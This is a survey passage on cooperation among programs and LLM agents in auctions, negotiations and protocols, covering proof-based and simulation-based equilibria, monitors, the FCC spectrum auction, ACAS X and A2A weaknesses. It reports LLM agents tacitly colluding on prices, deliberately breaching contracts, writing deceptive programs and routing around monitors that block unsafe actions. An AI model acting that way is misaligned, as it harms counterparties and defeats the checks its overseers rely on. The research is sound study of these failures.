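In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed letting each principal submit a program that reads the other program's source code before it acts. One such program helps if the other program is identical to itself, and otherwise refuses. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls it CliqueBot. If both principals submit CliqueBot, both carriers help. If one principal submits anything else, the other's carrier refuses and that principal gets at most 0, so both submitting CliqueBot is an equilibrium, which economists call a program equilibrium.

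Checking that two programs have identical text is fragile, because an extra space or a renamed variable stops both programs from cooperating. Comparing what the programs do would be better, but no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike.

There are also many other equilibria. Tennenholtz showed that programs can sustain any achievable result in which each side gets more than the minimum the other could hold it to. In one such result here, A always helps and B helps only 40 percent of the time, so A averages 0.2 and B averages 2.6. A accepts this because B's program would otherwise refuse to help, and A would get nothing. Readable code makes promises believable, but the principals still have to bargain over which promises to make.

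#### Cooperation through proofs

Barasz and colleagues proposed FairBot, a program that is less sensitive to wording. It searches for a proof that the other program will help it, and helps if it finds one. When two FairBots are paired, Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that they both help, even though each one's choice depends on the other's.

According to Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let P be the claim that both programs help. If P were provable, each program would find a proof that the other helps and so help, making P true. The formal system can prove this from the two programs' code. It can therefore prove P, so both searches succeed.

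The theorem's proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L is provable, then P is true." Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove both L and that L is provable, so it can prove P. By the theorem's assumption, P is then true. This shows that if L is provable, P is true, which is L itself. We have therefore proved L, so L is provable, and P follows.

FairBot refuses to help a program that always refuses, because a sound formal system contains no proof that such a program helps. Two FairBots written in different programming languages can still cooperate. But a real program can't search forever, so it needs a limit high enough for the proof to fit.

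#### Cooperation through simulation

Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 method needs no proofs. With a small probability ε, a program helps unconditionally. Otherwise, it runs the other program with its own code as input and copies what that program does.

Without ε, two such programs would simulate each other forever. If ε is 5 percent, each simulation has a 5 percent chance of being the last. There are 19 simulations on average, and fewer than one run in a hundred has more than 100. The innermost program helps, the program simulating it copies that choice, and so on up to the top, so both carriers always help.

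If B's principal submits a program that always refuses, A's program still helps it 5 percent of the time. B then averages 0.15 instead of 2, so B's principal has no reason to switch. A loses only 0.05 on average. The method also works against programs that are hard to understand, because A's program only has to run them. Oesterheld proved that the method corresponds to a repeated game in which each simulation represents an earlier round.

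All these results require each program to have the other's true code, and the principals to know the payoffs. Simulation also fails if a program can tell it is in a simulation, since it could help there and refuse in reality. The basic version works best with two players, because with three, each simulation can start two more, and the process may never end if ε is below one half.

### What carries over to language models

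FairBot's method does not work on language-model agents, because nobody can derive their behaviour from their weights. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* suggests treating the prompt as the program and the language model as the machine that runs it. Principals could then exchange prompts, but A's prompt might contain the cost that its sealed bid is meant to hide. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of the other side's program, which replaces the proof with a prediction that may be wrong.

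Simulation transfers more easily. If A's agent can run a copy of B's agent, it can do whatever the copy does without understanding how B's agent works. Random answers do no harm, because only the probability of helping matters in this game. But B would have to provide the copy, and each decision would take about 20 runs of a language model. B's agent would also have to behave the same way in a simulation as in a real exchange.

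A also has to know that B uses the agent it disclosed. Trusted hardware can confirm this through attestation, in which a protected part of the processor calculates a fingerprint of the loaded program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. A checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the disclosed program. This works only if the manufacturer is honest and nobody has extracted the key.

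A buyer could run its auction on such hardware. If the bids arrive encrypted and only the attested program can read them, the buyer can't tailor a fake bid to A's. It can still enter a fake bid blindly, but the program opens every bid, so the fake one only acts as a maximum price. These protections require that the buyer can't restart the auction after seeing the result.

Attestation is less informative about a language-model agent. The fingerprint can cover the weights, the prompt and the surrounding software, but the same model with the same prompt may accept a price today and reject it tomorrow. A zero-knowledge proof that a particular model produced an answer has the same limitation and takes far more computation. Guo measured an overhead of 110 to 190 times for each non-linear activation, one of the basic operations in a language model.

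Attestation is more useful for a short conventional program whose behaviour a verifier can prove, such as the bid filter described earlier. A language model could also write the program that acts for it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested leading language models in repeated games where players submit programs that others can read. The models had to predict and classify the strategies in such programs. They also wrote programs, which competed in pairs and in evolving populations. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, some maximised the player's own payoff, and some were deceptive.

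Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that such games are a workable setting for studying and encouraging cooperation. The games also make verification easier, because a submitted program is fixed during the game and the other side can analyse its code. But since language models also write deceptive programs, the other side has to verify what the code does, not just read it quickly.

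## Experiments on whether language-model agents behave as proofs assume

Proofs in mechanism design assume that each agent pursues its own payoff as well as it can. Proofs in formal verification usually assume that each agent carries out its part of the protocol, or at least sends only permitted messages. Researchers have run tens of thousands of simulated auctions and negotiations to test whether language-model agents meet either assumption.

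Some of the failures in these experiments are failures of competence, in which an agent tries to do what the theorem assumes but makes a mistake, such as bidding too low. Better models may stop making these mistakes. In a failure of assumption, the agent may make no mistake, but the theorem describes a different sort of agent or situation. Better models may not help with these failures, and could make some of them worse.

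### Bargaining and bidding over A2A

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested agents in bargaining, an auction and a three-way division of work, using messages modelled on the A2A standard. The agents ran on either Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 4 Scout, and each dealt only with copies of itself.

In the bargaining task, two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. Each agent values its preferred good at 2 per unit and the other at 1, and the agents prefer different goods. The highest total value is 400, reached when each agent takes all of its preferred good. Splitting both goods evenly, which looks fair, yields 300, or 75 percent of that. The experiment ran 30 trials in each of three conditions: the agents talked freely, followed a fixed message format, or followed the format while a program checked their messages.

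| Model | Condition | Reached agreement | Average share of best total, if agreed | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free talk | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Format and checker | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free talk | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
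| Llama 4 Scout | Format and checker | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

When they talked freely, both models did about as well as an even split. The 90 percent figure is probably too low, because two of the three conversations counted as failures had ended in agreements that the software missed. The checker hardly changed the averages. It made the results of Llama 3.1 8B more consistent, but the difference for Llama 4 Scout is small enough to be due to chance.

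In the auction, three agents with values of 40, 65 and 90 bid for one item, and the winner paid the second-highest bid. The agent with the highest value won all 30 auctions with each model, so the allocation was always efficient, but the two models bid differently. As that agent, Llama 4 Scout bid its true value of 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. These errors did no harm because the nearest rival valued the item at 65. Against a rival bidding 80, a bid of 75 would have missed a profitable purchase, and against one bidding 95, a bid of 100 would have won at a loss.

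The checker was running during these auctions and did not prevent the inaccurate bids. It compares each message with a list of rules. If a message breaks one, for example by revealing a bid early or making an offer after the deadline, the checker returns it to the sender for correction. Some suspicious messages, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its previous one, are delivered with a warning. The checker can also confirm that the bid an agent reveals is the one it committed to. But it has no information about what the item is worth to the agent, so it can't check whether a bid is honest. It also misses manipulation in ordinary language if the message has the right form.

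In the third task, three agents had six rounds to agree on who would do which of five jobs. Only 1 of 24 trials succeeded. This is weak evidence about what language models can do, because the code gave the same strict formatting instructions in every condition and saved no transcripts that could explain the failures. The rest of the study is also small. It used two open-weight Llama models, never tested them against each other, and repeated a single auction situation 30 times.

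### Bidding by older and newer models

Larger studies confirm that whether agents bid honestly depends on the model. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had older models bid against copies of themselves in groups of three, with values between $0 and $49. Some auctions used sealed bids, while in others the price rose in steps and each agent decided whether to stay in. Bidding one's value is a dominant strategy in both. The table gives the average difference between bid and value.

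| Model | Sealed bids | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

Li's students also did better with a rising price, perhaps because they could see how many rivals remained. The language models could not see this, so their improvement must have another cause.

Each model wrote a short plan before bidding, and the plans suggest where the errors come from. The most common plan was to bid slightly below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense if the winner pays its own bid but not if it pays the second-highest. GPT-4o apparently applied the same habit under every payment rule, since it planned to bid below its value in 66 percent of auctions where the winner paid the highest bid, 68 percent where it paid the second-highest and 60 percent where it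 paid the third-highest.

Small changes to the prompt had a large effect on bids. With the standard prompts, sealed bids differed from the bidder's value by $3.20 on average. Telling agents that a bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, reduced this error to $1.95. Explaining what happens after a win and after a loss reduced it to $1.29. Both reductions are statistically significant on their own but narrowly miss the usual threshold after a correction for the 20 prompts tested. Prompting agents to think about the other bidders increased the error from $3.16 to $3.93, perhaps because it encouraged guesses that a dominant strategy makes unnecessary.

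The bids were better after the sentence about winning and paying, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point, so a principal could not have detected the improvement by reading the plans.

Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in a system that assigns students to schools, where ranking schools honestly is a dominant strategy. The models put 4.2 percent of pairs of schools in the wrong order on average. When the prompt explained that a rejection only passes the application on to the next school, the error fell to 0.2 percent. The parents in Denver and New Orleans did not respond as well to an explanation of the rules.

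Newer models barely make these mistakes. With the standard prompts, bids by GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from their values by three cents on average. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that GPT-5 mini stayed within 1.4 percent of the theoretical bid in sealed-bid auctions where each agent knew its own value, while GPT-4o was off by 9 to 28 percent. Underbidding in these auctions therefore looks like a lack of competence that better models have largely overcome.

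GPT-5 mini produced no usable bids in the rising-price auctions. It correctly stated the dominant strategy at the start but never completed the procedure of answering "stay" or "exit" at each price. A program waiting for those answers would be stuck.

### When the agent has no fixed value

Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, bid its exact value in a second-price auction until Zhu and colleagues reworded the rule in terms of a "price to win" set by the other bids. Its bids then missed its value by $8.70 on average. In 145 plans, it correctly derived the formula for a different auction, one in which winners pay their own bids. With three bidders, that formula gives two thirds of the item's value. The rewording didn't affect GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini, so this was probably a failure of competence as well.

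In the auction experiments with private values, the prompt stated the agent's value to the dollar, so an honest bid was well defined. A real carrier's agent has to use fuel prices, the van's schedule and its principal's instructions to work out what a delivery would cost, and its answer may depend on how the request is worded. Guo proved that when valuations depend on the prompt in this way, no choice of payments can guarantee that honesty is a dominant strategy.

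The auctions closest to this situation are ones where the item is worth the same to everyone but each bidder has only a rough estimate of its value. The bidder with the most over-optimistic estimate tends to win, which economists call the winner's curse. Shah and colleagues found that even GPT-5 mini deviated from the theoretical benchmark in these auctions, by 15 percent when the winner paid the second-highest bid and by 30 percent when it paid its own. They recorded only 30 bids for each rule. Better models may estimate values more accurately, but they cannot recover a preference that the principal never expressed.

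### Negotiating and choosing among offers

Negotiation is harder to evaluate than an auction because it often has no dominant strategy. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) therefore compares agents' behavior with an equilibrium. In its 9,840 negotiations, which used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, a buyer that knew how much demand to expect negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller that didn't.

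The agents agreed 98.9 percent of the time, and their contracts captured 95.4 percent of the possible joint profit before counting the cost of delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. If waiting is costly, this delay wastes 21 to 34 percent of the possible profit, depending on how patient the parties are.

In 19.2 percent of negotiations, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party. The rate was 0.6 percent for mid-range models and zero for the flagships, so this is another mistake that better models avoid. A firm with a weaker model could use a short conventional program to reject any contract that would lose money.

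How buyers and sellers split the profit depended more on the model's vendor than on its capability. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers received 40 percent of the joint profit with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. Alibaba's flagship was capable, but as a seller it kept only 27 percent against other vendors' flagships. In the equilibrium, the split depends on what each side knows and how long it can wait, and the vendor has no effect.

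Newer models still have trouble when the future is uncertain. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated multi-week catering contracts. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. But in one setting where ingredient prices, spoilage and delivery losses varied widely, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them did better. The models added no clauses about what to do if something went wrong unless the prompt suggested it.

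An agent must also choose a trading partner. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, negotiate and pay. The best models came close to the ideal outcome, but only when search worked perfectly. Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. A proof that bidders should be honest is of little use if the buyer's agent ignores every bid after the first. Sellers would then compete on speed, and the lowest-cost carrier could lose to a more expensive one that replied faster.

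### Keeping prices high

Skill at making money can also lead an agent to violate a theorem's assumptions. Strategy-proofness covers agents that act alone, but sellers that compete repeatedly can keep prices high without discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), earlier pricing algorithms often needed long training periods to reach such prices, and competitors could exploit these algorithms. Language models can start with a few lines of instructions.

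Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices and profits and could leave notes for later rounds. Without being told to cooperate, they settled on prices well above the competitive level. Phrases in the prompt that a principal could easily think harmless affected how far above that level the prices settled.

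The researchers repeated the test with auctions, using two prompts that differed in one clause. Agents read in one prompt that lower bids mean lower payments and so higher profits when they win, and in the other that higher bids make winning more likely. Both statements are true, but agents given the first prompt bid less, which reduced the auctioneer's revenue. A firm could write such a prompt without intending to collude, and a regulator might find nothing improper in it.

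Later work examined when collusion breaks down. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, found that sellers colluded more when they could talk to each other, and that the tendency varied between models. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested agents that differ from each other, as agents from different firms usually do. Between similar agents, prices rose 22 percent above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10 percent when some agents were more patient than others, and to 7 percent when some had access to more data. Adding competitors also broke up the collusion, but pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not, because one agent led and the other followed.

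So the delivery auction is most at risk if a few carriers with similar agents bid against one another every week. More capable models will not remove this risk, since a profit-seeking agent is supposed to get high prices.

### Keeping a contract

Sajja and colleagues also tested whether agents carry out a contract once they have one. They wrote 180 catering contracts and had each model play the customer or the supplier against a conventional program. Against one program, which kept to the contract as long as the other side did, the models broke the contract in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol broke contracts most often. As a customer, it typically waited until all the food had arrived and then withheld the final payment. It earned 366 on average, compared with 344 for a program that kept to the contract.

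Breaches remained common even when the contracts were easy to fulfil, so difficulty doesn't explain them. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94 percent of breaches by customers and 56 percent of breaches by suppliers as deliberate.

The prompt told the agents to maximise their utility. An agent that breached early could lose its partner's cooperation, but one that breached at the very end faced no penalty. A self-interested agent would therefore withhold the last payment, as mechanism design predicts. But a proof that every run of a protocol can be completed assumes that the customer pays, so an agent in this game cannot satisfy the assumptions of both mechanism design and such proofs.

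When the prompt prohibited breaches or described the dealings as repeated, breaches fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent of games. The agents generally earned less as a result, and suppliers earned much less than the program that complied. A principal that cares only about profit therefore has a reason to omit such instructions. Better reasoning may not reduce breaches. *CoopEval* reports that recent models consistently defect in one-off social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and cites evidence that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less.

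Enforcement can make keeping a promise the profitable choice. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a board of red and blue squares. Each agent had coloured chips to pay for its moves but none of its partner's colour, so many boards required a trade. An agent could promise to pay for its partner's later moves and then refuse. In one version of the game, the agents first negotiated a contract, and a language model turned it into a list of payments that the game made automatically. An agent that couldn't make a promised payment scored zero. In tests with six models and 80 boards, these contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading.

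In the ARIA interview *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Samuele Marro describes a project that ARIA funded to help shape its Scaling Trust programme. Agents negotiate agreements, write them as programs and deploy them on a blockchain, where neither side can stop the programs from running. Marro says the project showed that agents can produce useful contracts and enforce them. The interview doesn't give the models, number of trials or success rates, so it shows that agents can do this but not how reliably. A blockchain can also enforce only what a program can observe. In a contract for a meal, for example, it can release the payment on time, but someone still has to report whether the food was edible.

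*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026), which Marro also worked on, argues that good rules cannot achieve everything. In its experiments with resource sharing and social dilemmas, agents did better if they gave some weight to others' welfare. Wyse and colleagues, by contrast, think agents should cooperate only when both sides gain, because people would not want an agent with access to their bank account to give money away, however good the cause. The theorem for VCG also assumes that each agent cares only about its own profit, so it does not cover a carrier's agent that cares about the buyer's costs.

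### Failures among agents with the same goal

Agents also fail when they have one principal and nothing to gain from cheating. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied records of agents working together on tasks such as programming. They developed a classification called MAST, which has 14 types of failure in three groups:

| Group | Examples | Approximate share |
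|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | An agent ignores its role, repeats a step or doesn't know when to stop | Just over 40% |
| Coordination between agents | An agent withholds information, ignores another's message or fails to ask a question | A third |
| Checking the result | The agents stop too early, or check the work badly or not at all | Just over a fifth |

Protocol languages could prevent some of these failures. For example, a program derived from a workflow determines when each agent sends a message and when the agent stops. But an agent that ignores the content of a message it receives still conforms to the protocol. The shares describe the systems and models in the sample, and newer models would probably make fewer of the simpler mistakes.

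### Translating requirements and blocking actions

Before anyone can verify that agents follow a requirement, someone has to write the requirement in a formal language. Language models were once poor at this. Dantas and colleagues report that, in the planning benchmark where GPT-4o's translations were almost always grammatical, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the models' translations had the right meaning.

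A more recent experiment had much better results, but on an easier task. Sajja and colleagues used Gemini 3.6 Flash to turn contracts negotiated by agents into formal constraints, and people who checked the translations found no errors. The contracts consisted mainly of prices, quantities and payment dates, and the agents had left out the conditional clauses that make real contracts hard to interpret. The result shows that a current model can reliably fill in a known structure, but not that it can formalise an instruction such as "don't commit us to anything risky".

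Wyse and colleagues required both agents to approve the formal version of their contract before it took effect. This safeguard can catch a translation that differs from what the agents meant, if they read it correctly. But if the principal's instructions were ambiguous, both agents may approve a contract that the principal never wanted.

A monitor that blocks unsafe actions while the system runs avoids the need to predict what a model will do. In one study of household agents that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65 percent. In another study, of agents that use tools to carry out transactions, the monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5 percent of tasks ended correctly and without breaking a rule. Blocked agents often found another unsafe way to proceed.

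A monitor that stops most unsafe actions can still let at least one through in many tasks. If an agent attempts ten unsafe actions during a task and each has an independent 6 percent chance of getting through, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one will. Blocking every action would be safe, but no task would be completed. Preventing unsafe actions is a safety property and completing tasks is a liveness property, and a monitor that only blocks actions can guarantee only the safety property.

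The 5 percent figure comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues rate seven of the nine main claims in their review at the lowest level of certainty. Monitoring doesn't always have this effect. In the TraceFix simulations, adding a monitor increased the share of runs that met every objective, probably because the agents also had a verified protocol that specified what they could do instead. More capable agents should be better at finding a safe alternative where one exists. If the rules leave no safe way to complete the task, the agent should stop and ask its principal, and the protocol has to include a way to ask.

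## Proofs and failures in deployed systems

Simulations can test whether agents meet a proof's assumptions. Once a system is in use, the proof's other assumptions matter too, such as those about who owns the bidders or how another aircraft will move.

### Buying back television licences

In March 2016 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began an auction to move radio spectrum from television to mobile internet. In one half, television stations competed to sell their broadcasting licences to the FCC, and in the other, phone companies bid for the spectrum this freed. When the auction closed a year later, stations had sold licences for $10.1 billion and phone companies had bid $19.6 billion.

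The stations that kept broadcasting had to fit into fewer channels without interfering with one another. Milgrom and Segal, who both advised the FCC on the design, explain in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (2019) why this ruled out a VCG auction. There were more than a million constraints on which station could use which channel, and even checking whether a given set of stations fits is NP-hard. VCG calculates each payment from the difference between two optimal totals. With about 2,000 stations, a 1 percent error in one total is worth as much as 20 average stations, far more than the payment to any single station.

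The FCC used falling prices instead:

1. Each station receives a high opening offer for its licence.
2. In each round, the FCC lowers some of the offers. A station whose offer falls can quit and keep broadcasting.
3. Before lowering an offer, the FCC checks that it could still find a channel for that station. If it can't, the offer stays where it is and the station sells at that price.

Milgrom and Segal estimate that there were about 75,000 of these checks. If the software found no answer in time, the FCC assumed the station would not fit. A slow check could therefore make the FCC pay too much, but could never leave a station without a channel.

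For the owner of a single station, the obviously dominant strategy is to bid honestly, staying in while the offer is at least what the station is worth and then quitting. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) points out that this is clear even to someone who doesn't know how the FCC chooses its offers. The owner doesn't have to trust the FCC to follow its own rules either. The owner only needs to know that offers never rise and that a station can quit whenever its offer falls.

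Milgrom and Segal also prove that no group of owners can all gain by coordinating their lies. The theorem doesn't cover side payments, so a winner could still pay a losing station to raise its price, as A could pay B in the delivery auction.

The auction gives up some efficiency in return, because it never searches for the best set of stations to buy. The loss seems small. In five simulations of a scaled-down version, the value of the stations that went off the air was within 10 percent of the minimum, and the FCC paid 24 percent less on average than it would have under VCG.

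### Owners with several stations

All these results assume that each bidder has only one station to sell. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a bidder has more than one. In its example, three stations compete for one remaining channel, and the price starts at 900.

| Station | Owner | Value as a broadcaster |
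|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firm X | 100 |
| 2 | Firm Y | 500 |
| 3 | Firm X | 300 |

If both firms are honest, station 2 quits at 500 and takes the channel. Firm X sells its two stations for 500 each and makes a profit of 600. If Firm X instead withdraws station 3 at the start, that station takes the channel, and the FCC has to buy the other two at 900 each. Firm X then makes a profit of 800 on station 1 alone. The FCC pays 1,800 instead of 1,000 for the same number of licences, and a station worth 500 goes off the air instead of one worth 300.

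In the real auction, the FCC multiplied a common base price by each station's "broadcast volume", which was higher for stations that reached more people or interfered with more of their neighbours. Let φ be a station's volume, v its value, and s the base price at which Firm X would sell both stations if everyone were honest. Withholding station 3 then pays if

(900 − s) φ₁ > s φ₃ − v₃

The left side is the extra money for station 1, and the right side is the profit Firm X gives up on station 3. In the example, every φ is 1 and s is 500, so the gain is 400 and the sacrifice is 200. This strategy works best for an owner that withholds a low-volume station and sells a high-volume one.

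Many owners could have tried it. Doraszelski and colleagues studied 1,670 stations held by 482 owners. In 124 of the 202 local markets, at least one owner had several stations. They estimated what each station was worth and simulated the auction with both honest and strategic bidding. Strategic bidding raised total payments by 13.5 percent for the amount of spectrum the FCC finally cleared, and by 42.4 percent for the larger amount it originally wanted. Owners of single stations gained almost as much, although they bid honestly.

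The model behind these percentages makes strong assumptions of its own, for instance that owners know one another's values and that every eligible station takes part. Its simulated payments were also well below the real ones. Doraszelski and colleagues attribute much of the gap to simplifications that they believe lead them to understate the effect.

Real bidders' behaviour provides some evidence of withholding, though not proof. Before the auction, three private equity firms bought 48 stations for at least $380 million. They sold only 19 of them to the FCC, at a profit of about $938 million, and soon afterwards sold another 26 elsewhere at a loss of about $25 million. However, the FCC bought far fewer licences than it had planned, so some of the 26 might have gone unsold even with honest bids.

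A small rule change, barring owners from withholding a low-volume station while selling a high-volume one, would have cut the simulated increase in payments by 71 to 89 percent. Microeconomic Insights' *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction*, a summary by the same researchers, leaves open whether this rule would survive a legal challenge. They still consider the auction a success overall. The theorem was correct, and Milgrom and Segal had stated that it applied only to single sellers.

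### Two aircraft and a pilot

A proof about aircraft depends on what another pilot will do in the next half minute, which nobody can look up the way the FCC could look up who owned a station.

The US Federal Aviation Administration has developed ACAS X to prevent mid-air collisions. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X issues an advisory that tells the pilot to climb or descend at a certain rate. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) identified the positions and speeds of the two aircraft for which an advisory is safe. They proved the result with software for hybrid systems, which combine step-by-step decisions with continuous motion.

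*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) sets out the form of the theorem. With L for the test that an advisory has to pass, it is roughly

start ∧ L → [(advise; fly)*] no collision

Here "advise" means that the system either keeps the current advisory or chooses a new one that passes L, and "fly" means that both aircraft move for a while. The star allows any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". So if the first advisory and every later one pass L, the aircraft never collide. Jeannin and colleagues wrote L in two ways and proved them equivalent. One is the direct condition that the aircraft stay far enough apart at every future moment, and the other is an explicit formula that software can evaluate.

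According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), the proof took people hundreds of hours. The model is a side view of the encounter. The two aircraft approach each other at a constant horizontal speed, and the intruder's vertical speed is also constant. The pilot's aircraft follows a parabola while its vertical speed changes, then a straight line.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose two aircraft at the same height will pass in 20 seconds and need at least 100 feet of vertical separation. ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 25 feet per second. The pilot takes 5 seconds to react, and the aircraft's climb rate then increases by 8 feet per second every second. The aircraft rises 39 feet in the roughly 3 seconds it takes to reach the required rate, and another 297 feet in the time that remains. The two aircraft pass 336 feet apart, so the advisory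 is safe.

If the pilot takes 15 seconds to react, the two aircraft pass only 86 feet apart. They pass at the same distance if the pilot reacts on time but the intruder climbs at 25 feet per second for the last 10 seconds. A theorem can cover the slow pilot if its designers choose a longer reaction time, but the model doesn't allow for a climbing intruder.

Jeannin and colleagues also compared their test with the advisories of the real system. An earlier paper by the team, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describes cases in which an ACAS X advisory conflicts with the theorem. Such a conflict doesn't mean that the aircraft would have crashed, because the basic test requires an advisory to stay safe forever without a second one, while the real system can correct itself a few seconds later. The team therefore extended the proof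 to cover later advisories. The comparison still gave the system's engineers specific situations to examine.

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, object that earlier analyses severely restricted the intruder's manoeuvres, which limits the guarantees' value in real encounters. They model the encounter as a game that includes the intruder's decisions, as in the ATL formulas described earlier. This gives a stronger guarantee, but fewer advisories meet it. If the intruder may climb at any moment, the advisory in the example fails the test, even in encounters where the intruder actually flies level.

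### Weaknesses in the rules themselves

An intruder that climbs violates an assumption of the proof. Coordination can also fail when every agent follows the rules, if the rules are incomplete.

In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for such omissions in A2A, the standard for messages between agents. They assumed that each party meets every requirement, follows every recommendation and switches on every optional safeguard. A weakness that remains under these conditions would not show up when a company's software is tested for conformity, because the software would pass.

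A2A's specification is mostly ordinary English, so the researchers first needed a model of it. Language models split the text into 929 statements, and people checked the results between stages. Only 283 statements described states or changes of state. From these, the language models built a state machine with 37 states and 76 transitions, which covers an interaction from when one agent discovers another to the end of the task. The researchers then searched the state machine for permitted sequences of steps that violate a security goal stated in the specification.

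Five searches produced 17 candidates, and an automatic check rejected one. The researchers reviewed the remaining 16 by hand. One was a duplicate and existing rules prevented four, which left 11 weaknesses. For comparison, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the state machine. It proposed nine weaknesses, and all failed the same check, mostly because an existing rule prevented them.

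The researchers describe three of the 11 in detail:

| What a principal would expect | What the specification lacks | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No stranger can join my agent's conversation | Conversations have no owner | Tie each conversation to the client that started it |
| I can tell who is asking for my credentials | An agent knows only the agent directly before it in a chain | Attach a signed record of who started the task and who passed it on |
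| An agent has the skills it advertises | Agents describe their own skills, and nobody confirms them | Let a third party certify skills |

For these three, Lotfi and colleagues also built small models and searched them for counterexamples with the tools Alloy and TLC. Each model included A2A's existing protections, but each search found a counterexample. When they added the proposed remedy, the property held.

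Two of the other weaknesses concern liveness. Agents can delegate a task in a circle, so that each waits for the next. A task that pauses to ask for more information can wait forever because the specification sets no time limit. The auction in which a buyer waits for a bid from a crashed carrier has the same flaw.

The list of 11 weaknesses is probably incomplete. When the researchers tried their method on 14 protocols whose state machines were already known, it found 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, and a missing transition can hide a weakness. But the study covers the specification, not the software that companies run, and a careful developer could fix some of the weaknesses without waiting for the standard to change. The researchers reported the two most serious weaknesses to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on changes.

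The history of MPAC illustrates why expert review is no substitute for this kind of search. MPAC is a protocol for agents with different principals, and it has separate state machines for agents' plans, their actions and how they settle conflicts. Its designers report that early versions contained errors in how these machines interact, and that finding them took several rounds of audit. A common mistake in early drafts let a participant declare itself the arbiter of a conflict and then approve its own solution.

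The designers also had two implementations written independently, in different programming languages, and the two exchanged 14 messages without deviation. This is good evidence that the specification is clear, but both implementations could still be following a bad rule.

A model checker would suit this problem, and the designers plan to use one. The state machines for plans, operations and conflicts have six states each, so one plan, one operation and one conflict have at most 216 joint states. Five of each could have about 470 billion, which helps to explain why human auditors missed errors. Many such errors need only two or three participants, so checking even the smaller case would be worthwhile.

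### What a signature protects

Payments are well suited to guarantees because errors cost money and cryptography is well understood. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets shopping agents pay on behalf of their users. Since April 2026 it has also covered purchases made while the user is away.

Suppose a user wants running shoes for at most $100. The user signs a mandate with this limit and leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs the cart's contents. The agent then signs a purchase mandate and a payment mandate, each containing a fingerprint of that cart. The shop and the payment provider check the signatures, the fingerprints and the limit before any money moves.

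If nobody can forge signatures and all the software follows the protocol, these checks guarantee that nobody can change the cart after the agent has signed, use the payment for a different cart or charge $120. But if a misleading product description persuades the agent to buy a terrible pair for $99, every check still passes.

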